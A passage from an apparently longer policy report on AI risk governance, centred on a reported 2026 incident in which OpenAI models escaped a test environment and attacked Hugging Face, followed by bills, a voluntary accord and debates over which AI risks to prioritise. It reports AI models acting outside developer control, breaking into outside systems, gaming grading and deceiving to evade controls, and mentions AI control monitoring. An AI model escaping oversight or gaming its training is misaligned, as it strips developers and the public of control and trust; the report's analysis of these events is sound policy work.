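| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1824: *Aetna* explosion | 1852: federal inspections with a pressure test | At least 2,300 deaths | Mostly, though the *Sultana* exploded in 1865 |
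| Millennium bug | 1971: Bemer's article | Late 1990s: repairs, mostly voluntary | Scattered faults | Yes |

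## How governments and companies have responded to visible AI dangers

The accident at Three Mile Island had no detectable victims, yet it changed how American companies ran their reactors. Some AI security experts thought governments would need a similar shock before they regulated AI. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The next day Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether this was the shock those experts had in mind. By early December the attack had led to a voluntary agreement and several bills in Congress, none of which had become law.

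### What lasted from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the dangers of AI were front-page news. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

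President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The institute that Britain set up around the time of the Bletchley summit has lasted longer and still tests new models.

The main binding rules came from legislatures. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

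California has required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, but such an order can't cancel a state law by itself.

These rules fit the July attack badly. California's law, for example, makes a loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or injury. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the British institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation doesn't cover what companies do with models internally.

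### The alarm over Mythos

The US government had already taken much stronger action against an AI model, without a new law. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June Trump ordered agencies to strengthen their networks and invited companies to let the government test new models for 30 days before release. His order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence.

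Later that week Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos. The government responded with export controls on both models, and Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. According to OpenAI, the government asked it around the same time to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model became widely available on 9 July, after talks about its safeguards.

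Within about three months of Mythos's debut, officials had forced one company to withdraw its models and persuaded another to delay a release. They acted before any disaster, so this is a good example of a timely response in the narrow sense. But the decisions depended on the judgment of a few officials, who could be less strict next time. The officials were also worried about what customers might do with a model. GPT-5.6 Sol later turned out to be one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, and better safeguards against customer misuse do little about a model that escapes from its own developer's tests.

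### Letters and reports

The first official reaction, in July, was mild. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) quoted a White House official saying that the president's technology adviser was monitoring the situation. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Democrats (2026). On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a separate letter requesting the models' activity logs.

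OpenAI published a report on 26 August, along with an assessment by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The outside assessment was useful, but OpenAI set its limits. Kahn (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could study only part of what had happened. They had no access to the internal model most responsible for the attack, and OpenAI had not kept about 10% of the logs. Kahn cited the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation like this.

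Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply to his letter insufficient. He complained that the company had not released the logs, said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or disclosed what danger level it had assigned to the models before testing them. He gave OpenAI until 15 September to answer, but an individual member of Congress can't force a company to reply.

The companies changed some practices faster than Congress could. After finding similar incidents with its own Claude models, Anthropic temporarily paused its riskiest evaluations and some of its training. It then strengthened its test environments and added software to detect escape attempts. OpenAI took similar steps and planned to have other AI models monitor the written reasoning of the models it tests. That monitoring may be less reliable than it sounds, because when Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt,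 used AI models to analyse the logs of the attack, he found that the models often missed key details or were wrong.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency. A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

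That would be a real power to stop a model, but the bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The July attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The system must also have cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. If the earnings threshold applies to each model separately, a new model would be exempt when people know least about it. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research had a similar gap, since it would not have prevented the accidents that prompted it.

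The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to a broader draft that the two had written before the disclosure. Like the designers of many earlier safeguards, they already had a proposal when the issue drew attention.

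The FRONTIER Act could also weaken existing safeguards. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Critics had already objected to the earlier draft, which would have overridden state AI rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not yet turned it into a bill.

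In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler kill switch that companies would control. On 16 September he asked the Senate to approve his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He instead proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

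Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, and a third, Mark Warner, wanted the National Security Agency to test them before release. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no bill had enough support to pass. None of these bills had become law by the end of November, and the Kill Switch Act was still in committee.

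### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI. Two other large AI companies, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each signatory should have:

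1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including during training.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor that checks them too.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer includes making sure models don't hack into other systems, so the accord addresses the July attack. By then Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems without permission, and Meta had reported a testing incident of its own. But the accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

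It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force.

| Days after disclosure | Date | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 23 July 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts |
| 36 | 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report |
| 70 | 29 September | Six companies sign the accord |
| 135 | 3 December | The companies agree on dates |
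| 163 | 31 December | Deadline to form safety teams and hire auditors |
| 194 | 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum internal standards |

The wording leaves some room for delay. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

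### Voluntary promises or law?

Supporters of voluntary measures make several arguments. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said companies could police themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused leading companies of wanting complicated rules that smaller rivals couldn't follow.

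Trump is right that the government has some power, as Anthropic learned in June. The other two arguments are weak against the main bills. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act is a moratorium, and the Kill Switch Act would exempt almost every start-up because few can spend $100 million training one model.

A better argument for voluntary measures is that they are quick to adopt and change. The six companies signed an accord in 70 days, while Congress had still not passed a bill after 135. Lawmakers also know much less than the companies about how to contain a model, and they could easily write a bad rule into law. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, suggested that the industry should first work out its own rules and Congress could then make some of them law. The companies left room for this by accepting in the accord that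 legislation may eventually make sense.

The critics want legislation sooner. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen objects that AI companies largely decide for themselves how to test a model, how much risk to accept and what to tell the public. He wants mandatory pre-release testing and incident reports, independent assessments, and a government body with clear authority to step in. He accepts that voluntary cooperation can be useful but doesn't think it can settle how much risk the rest of society should bear.

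The nuclear industry's record mostly supports the critics. Its self-regulation worked after Three Mile Island, but in that industry an accident at one company could ruin the others, and a government regulator could shut a plant. AI companies have less reason to police one another, because a scandal at one may send its customers to a rival. Export controls can take a model off the market, but officials have no routine process for deciding when to use them. An auditor who finds a serious fault under the accord has no regulator to report it to.

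### Adequate and in time?

Under the accord, each company will have minimum internal standards for its own controls, so what counts as adequate could differ between companies. The measures also differ greatly in who could stop a model and what penalty a company would face for ignoring them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
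| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | None |
| California law | In force | The company | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Kill Switch Act | In committee | Department of Homeland Security | $20 million a day |

The European rules look strongest as written, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. California's fine is too small to matter much to a company that spends billions of dollars a year. The law may still be useful, because a company that publishes a safety plan can embarrass itself by breaking it.

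The response was fast by historical standards. The nuclear industry took nine months to found its inspection body after Three Mile Island, and the first worldwide limits on ozone-depleting chemicals took 15 years. But AI changes much faster than reactors or refrigerators. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had recently been doubling about every four months. If that pace continued, the length would have reached about 1.5 times its level at OpenAI's disclosure by the time of the accord, and 2.2 times by 3 December. It would reach three times that level by the end of January, when the companies' minimum standards are due.

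A model's danger doesn't grow in exact proportion to the length of the tasks it can do, so these multiples are only a rough guide, but they show how quickly a safeguard could become outdated. A test environment that contains this winter's models may not contain next summer's, and the accord has no schedule for raising its standards as models improve.

### Worried voters with other priorities

Polls in 2026 found widespread fear of AI. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported record anxiety in September, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which most Americans thought AI might wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.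 Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that people worried much more about humans using AI to hurt others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These fears did not put AI near the top of voters' priorities in the November midterm elections. The economy came first in a Pew survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*), and the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led in a Gallup poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). An AP-NORC survey also asked about AI, which ranked well behind the economy and living costs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). The same article mentioned a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People may find it easier to organise against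 a new building nearby than against a model in a company's test environment.

The two sets of polls are compatible because a person can tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival and still vote based on grocery prices. If 86% of voters want safety standards but few would change their vote over them, a senator loses little by doing nothing. During a week of alarming headlines about AI in mid-September, Senate Republicans hardly discussed regulating it at their regular policy lunch. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but did not expect them to act quickly.

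The elections may matter more than the polls, because Democrats will control the House from January and have chosen Lieu for their fourth-highest post there. He wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before January. If it doesn't, he will be in a better position to bring the bill back, though it would still have to pass the Senate and would probably need Trump's signature.

### Are AI companies repeating old mistakes?

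Even well-designed rules can fail if the people who apply them get used to danger. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that this is already happening at AI companies. They take Vaughan's idea from the *Challenger* disaster and add Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Across the three cases they identify four mechanisms, which they also see in AI companies:

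- **Production pressure.** NASA had a launch schedule to keep, and Boeing had to compete with Airbus. AI companies are racing one another, and the United States is racing China, so people who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous.
- **False assurance from success.** When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, its managers take this as evidence that the model and its tests were good enough. The next, more capable model then starts from a lower standard of proof.
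- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers and product teams work in separate parts of a company, and a worrying test result may never reach anyone with the power to delay a release.
- **Weak independent oversight.** AI companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft.

A company can drift towards disaster even if nobody is reckless or dishonest and it completes every safety check. Barkett and colleagues therefore think more checks won't be enough. They want safety staff to be able to stop a release without permission from the managers trying to meet a deadline. They also propose an independent investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which studies plane crashes and publishes its findings. OpenAI could not have limited such a body's investigation to six days.

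The comparison is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them well. They acknowledge that these cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. Estimating that frequency would require studying organisations that had the same problems but no disaster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of organisations with dangerous technology have a disaster, and that 90% of those show all four mechanisms. If 80% of the safe organisations also show all four, finding them at an AI company raises its estimated chance of disaster only from 5% to about 6%. If 20% of the safe ones do, the chance rises to 19%. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined. The finding makes it more likely that AI companies have the problem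 too, but also suggests that many organisations have it without suffering a disaster.

Researchers could collect each company's published safety policies and note when it loosened or tightened them. The company is probably learning if the changes follow new safety evidence, and probably drifting under competitive pressure if they follow rivals' releases. Nobody has yet done this systematically.

Evidence from the summer of 2026 is mixed. Anthropic paused part of its work after its own incidents, which suggests it learned from them. But the main American response left companies to write their own standards and choose their own auditors, the arrangement that Barkett and colleagues blame for the 737 MAX.

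### The case record

This table covers the danger that AI models act outside their developers' control. The time from warning to safeguard can't be measured yet, because no binding safeguard has been shown to work against this danger.

| Entry | AI models acting outside their developers' control |
| --- | --- |
| First credible warning | Hard to date. Researchers had warned of it for years before the extinction statement of May 2023 |
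| Wide attention | 2023 for AI risk in general, July 2026 for this danger |
| First binding safeguard | August 2025: EU rules for the most powerful models. January 2026: California's law. Neither prevented the July attack |
| Date it became adequate | Not yet, and nobody has agreed on a standard |
| Harm in the meantime | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies |
| Whether it lasted | Biden's 2023 order did not. The EU and California rules are still in force |

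## What the record implies for choosing which AI risks to work on

One popular rule for choosing which AI risk to work on is to avoid those that others will handle anyway, because more work on them achieves little, however large the risk. The rule depends on the *default response*, which is what governments, companies and researchers would do about a danger without extra effort from specialists.

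Suppose Risk A is conspicuous and would do 100 units of harm, and others have an 80% chance of handling it by default. The expected remaining harm is 20 units. Risk B is obscure and would do 50 units of harm, but others have only a 30% chance of handling it, so the expected remaining harm is 35 units. B should come first, even though A would do twice as much harm if it weren't handled.

The arithmetic is correct, but the ranking depends on the assumed 80% chance that others will handle A. If the chance is only 50%, A leaves 50 units and comes first, as it does at any chance below 65%. We can't get the right figure from history, because nobody has a representative sample of past dangers. But there are reasons to distrust a high one, since leaded gasoline and unsafe nuclear weapons both stayed in use for decades after people knew what was wrong.

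### Will researchers fix what they see?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah gave an extremely rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra help from those already worried about it. He was then a PhD student and now leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. He expected AI to improve gradually and fail in small ways before it failed catastrophically. He thought researchers would respond to the small failures by fixing the underlying problem, partly because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He cited unfair AI systems as an example, since they had prompted a great deal of research once somebody noticed them.

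Shah knew that others expected researchers to make superficial fixes and carry on. Leaded gasoline companies did roughly that when they made their factories safer but did nothing about the exhaust. Shah also said historical case studies could change his mind. The record partly supports him, because American nuclear power companies reformed themselves after an accident that hurt nobody. They knew another accident could ruin them all, which resembles his point that developers share the danger.

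His 90% estimate depended on gradual progress. In his Alignment Newsletter, he put the chance of doom at 70% if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, though with much more uncertainty.

In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Shah still expected people to see problems coming. But he advised outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic". He said the companies do care about safety, but a model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements at once, and a change that improves one can damage others. A company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time.

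He was more worried about governance than about technical research. AI that speeds up the development of new models should also speed up safety research, because the work is similar. Governance needs different skills, and the people who do it may not want to use AI to speed it up. If he is right, the default response will be stronger for a fault that engineers can fix than for one that needs a law.

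Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, was another relative optimist in 2019. He estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that more work could cut that loss to 5%. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported his warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought training was rewarding models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models were learning to game the grading.

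He has probably become more worried, but one statement gives the share of value lost over the whole future, and the other gives the chance of an event within three years. Even for the same period, the two measures can differ widely. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the future is worth 100 and AI has a 5% chance of destroying it. In the second, other disasters will leave a future worth only 1, and AI has a 60% chance of destroying that. The overall chance that AI destroys the future is 32.5%, but the expected loss of value is only about 5.5%, because nearly all the value is in the first situation. Readers of the newsletter complained that the 10% was easy to mistake for an ordinary probability.

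### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2023 that people worried about AI had relied on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", imagining that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. As counterevidence, he cited President Biden's executive order, the summit in Britain and the statement on extinction, all of which came while AI had done little harm. He expected regulation to arrive anyway, so he wanted specialists to concentrate on making it good and on problems that others would miss, such as a slow drift in the values of future AI systems.

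Barnett did not especially trust governments. He cited a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from breaking digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. Some critics think the law discouraged encryption research.

He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models. The rules might require developers to test a model in a simulation, check its answers with a separate lie detector or examine its inner workings for hidden motives.

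So far, no American law requires this, though California has come closest. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill behind the state's AI law lists deception as a "critical safety incident" if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. But a duty to report deception doesn't oblige developers to look for it, and Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law requires neither independent audits nor red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

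Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing such a model. Another is still a discussion draft.

Forecasters disagree about how likely the United States is to adopt AI safeguards before 2035. In February 2026, a related question listed on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* showed an 82% chance that the country would adopt rules with mechanisms for uncovering AI deception before 2035. In June, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a 45% chance, from 34 forecasters, that it would require tests of some AI systems for catastrophic risks before 2035. The Metaculus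 question is stricter because accredited bodies would have to do the testing. Both figures predate the July attack on Hugging Face.

Barnett's forecast therefore still looks reasonable, with eight years to go. He was right that people would pay attention. But the executive order he called a clear sign did not last, and even if his forecast comes true, a rule adopted in 2034 could be far too late.

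### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people expect the default response to improve after a warning shot. A 2026 LessWrong analysis by supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development lists what such an event would need. It would have to happen early enough and be vivid, sudden and surprising, and people would have to blame AI for it and want less AI as a result. A workable policy should also be ready, though the analysis didn't grade events on that.

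An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid, but showing that a chatbot had helped someone make the virus would be even harder than tracing the origin of COVID-19, which scientists still disagree about. The chatbot company's records might prove it, if the company had kept them and was willing to share them. Even with that proof, governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines.

A cyberattack has a similar problem. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the shutdown that followed caused fuel shortages across the Southeast. If an AI ran such an attack, it would get plenty of attention, but people already expect cyberattacks, and many would conclude that they needed AI for defense. The LessWrong analysis found it quite plausible that no warning shot would produce an adequate response.

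The analysis's conditions may be too strict, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole. The analysis also left rogue AI systems, the category closest to the July attack, for later work. Blame for that attack was unusually easy to establish because OpenAI itself named the culprits, yet the main result in the United States was a voluntary accord. This supports the analysis's general pessimism, if not every item on its list.

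Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the public has to be prepared before an AI disaster happens. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update, relatives suspect murder, and by the time investigators find the real cause most people have lost interest. She contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT, when she knew enough about language and computing to see at once what it meant. Within months she had left her job to campaign. She wants campaigners to teach people why AI is dangerous in general, since nobody can predict which event will come first.

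One reader replied that if opportunities come in short bursts, campaigners should also keep detailed proposals ready and avoid using up their credibility too early. Kingdon's work on policy windows supports this, and so do the many reforms for which somebody already had a bill or a design ready.

Another 2026 essay argues that no disaster is needed to make governments act. In the past, politicians could usually wait for the first accident because it was unlikely to kill them, whereas a single AI catastrophe could kill everyone. The essay predicts that once leaders understand this, they will treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had set one off.

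The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because leaders who share a fear of a weapon can still fear each other more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The great powers took such ideas seriously for a few years, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

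The same problem could arise with AI. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States give China equal access to computer chips if China agrees to ban AI systems that improve themselves. It concedes that Americans would resist this and that China might take the lead. A president who feared AI could still refuse such a deal.

### Could solving a problem make things worse?

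So far, the worst that could happen to someone who chose a conspicuous problem was to waste their time. In November 2025 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that they might do harm. His argument goes as follows:

1. Some safety problems are *legible*, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand them. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while these look unsolved.
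2. Other problems are *illegible*, because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well go ahead with these unsolved.
3. Unsolved legible problems therefore delay deployment.
4. Solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
5. So work on legible problems may do little good or even make a catastrophe more likely. Making an illegible problem legible could be almost as useful as solving it.

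One of Dai's examples is whether AI systems are good at philosophy. An AI might follow instructions, pass every safety test and still give its users terrible advice about what is worth wanting. The company's managers would see no reason in the test results not to release it. Dai adds that problems leaders don't understand are often obscure to researchers and funders too, so few people work on them.

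The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 fit Hatz's account, because the government lifted them once the company had dealt with a fault that officials could understand. Hatz also describes a mathematical model of technology races, by Stafford and colleagues, in which investing in safety can raise overall risk by encouraging people to deploy less mature systems sooner.

But leaders don't always wait for known problems to be solved before deploying AI. One reader of Dai's post pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy AI regardless of its known faults, solving a legible problem doesn't speed up deployment, and it becomes more urgent because the fault will otherwise remain in the deployed product.

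Researchers may also need to do legible work before they can solve less legible problems. In a version of this objection that Dai attributes to Christiano, learning to align today's models may give researchers the knowledge and skills they need to align much more capable ones, which is a harder and less legible problem. Dai responds by asking whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. That is a good question, but it doesn't show that researchers can skip the more legible work.

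Another reader suspected that some problems are illegible because they aren't serious. If people have discussed a problem for years and nobody can explain how it would lead to a catastrophe, perhaps it wouldn't. This is a useful test, but a clear explanation doesn't always persuade people quickly. Leaded gasoline went on sale even though Clark had clearly warned in 1922 about lead in busy streets.

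Dai also suggested telling leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so they shouldn't deploy just because the visible ones look solved. Then no one would have to explain each obscure problem to them separately. But a leader who accepted this advice would have no obvious way to know when deployment had become safe.

### Adding tractability and the cost of faster deployment

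How much harm one more team could prevent depends on both the harm left after the default response and *tractability*, or how easily extra work reduces the risk. For example, a new team might remove 10% of the harm left by Risk A but only 5% of the harm left by Risk B, because B is harder to study.

The calculation should also include the downside Dai identifies. If progress on A brings deployment forward and cuts the chance that others handle B in time from 30% to 26%, then with 50 units of harm at stake, expected harm rises by 2 units.

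| | Risk A, if others have an 80% chance of handling it | Risk A, if they have a 50% chance | Risk B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm left by default | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Harm a new team removes | 2 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Cost of faster deployment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 0 | 3 | 1.75 |

Based on tractability alone, A would come first in both cases. With Dai's cost included, A comes first only if the default response is weak. If there is only a 50% chance that leaders would wait for a solution to A, the expected cost falls to 1 unit, and the net benefit of working on A becomes 1 or 4. B still comes first in the optimistic case and A in the pessimistic one. These numbers are invented, but they show why two careful people can agree on how dangerous the risks are and choose different work.

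Tractability also depends on timing. The economist Robin Hanson, whom AI Impacts also interviewed, thought about a hundred people were enough for the moment, because effort achieves more once a problem is clear. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord drew the opposite lesson from the atomic bomb. Soviet spies learned key ideas despite the secrecy at Los Alamos, so Ord expects rival AI teams to stay close behind the leader. A leading team that left its safety work until the last moment would then have very little time to do it.

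A team can also achieve more if its work is easy to adopt. Shah said the outside research most useful to Google DeepMind had been on AI control, meaning ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do. Redwood Research supplied a method for comparing how safe and how useful different precautions were. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, and the research affected how it did so. Shah advises outsiders to explain exactly what a company should do and why doing it won't harm anything else the company cares about.

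It may help to divide a risk into smaller parts before estimating the response it will get by default. For example, someone who dismissed the whole danger of rogue models because many people already work on it would miss the gap that the Kill Switch Act might leave for models still in testing. Unglamorous jobs such as checking audits and updating old rules may also be neglected, even when the danger itself is widely discussed.

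### What 272 experts thought

Estimates of harm are hard to find, but a large survey gives some rough ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

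For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies added no new safeguards, and again on the assumption that they made practical, cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks they rated most severe:

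| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | With practical efforts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order means little, because the average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The last column is more useful because it is the survey's closest measure of the harm left after a reasonable default response. Dangerous capabilities and weapons are among the most conspicuous AI risks, yet they tied with environmental harm for the highest figures. Based on these figures, it would be a mistake to avoid working on a risk just because it is already well known.

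The numbers have serious limits. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and forecasting tournaments have usually produced lower estimates than specialists have. A $100 billion loss is a much smaller disaster than a million deaths, so two risks with the same percentage could differ greatly in severity. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how tractable each risk was. They also warn that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change, which would make gradual risks rank lower.

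### Losing control slowly

One candidate for a subtle risk is *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over their societies as AI takes over what they used to do. Saeri and colleagues summarise the argument. Economies need workers, and states and cultures depend on human thought and consent. This gives ordinary people some power, because they can strike, stop buying a product or vote against a government. If AI can replace people in each of these roles, threatening to withdraw their work or support becomes less effective.

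In 2019, Shah described a similar scenario in which people might hand one job after another to AI systems that did it better, until the systems ran the whole economy and people had little say. He thought this could amount to losing control of the future without any AI deceiving anyone. His 90% estimate covered only AI systems working against people, so it didn't include this scenario.

Gradual disempowerment has most of the features that made lead from car exhaust easy to ignore. It happens on no particular date and has no obvious victim, and each step may look like an improvement. A company that replaces its accountants with AI saves money this year, and its customers may get better accounts. Shah's main reason for optimism, that researchers will notice failures and fix them, is weaker when nothing appears to have failed.

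Experts have noticed it, though. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes the loss of human agency among its 24 risks, and 23.5% of the experts named the concentration of power as one of their top three concerns. The risk is obscure mainly in that nobody has a ready safeguard. Making a model safer to use wouldn't stop it from replacing workers. Saeri and colleagues think such problems need competition policy, labour protections and changes in how societies are governed, which are outside the job of a company's safety team. Someone who knows labour law might therefore contribute more here than another machine-learning researcher.

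### Risks that nobody can clear up

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has suggested another reason why people worry most about certain risks, which is that those risks are hard to study. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it about a 10% chance of ending in disaster by default. Studying the threat properly will usually make them less worried, but if they can't do that, their estimate stays at about 10%.

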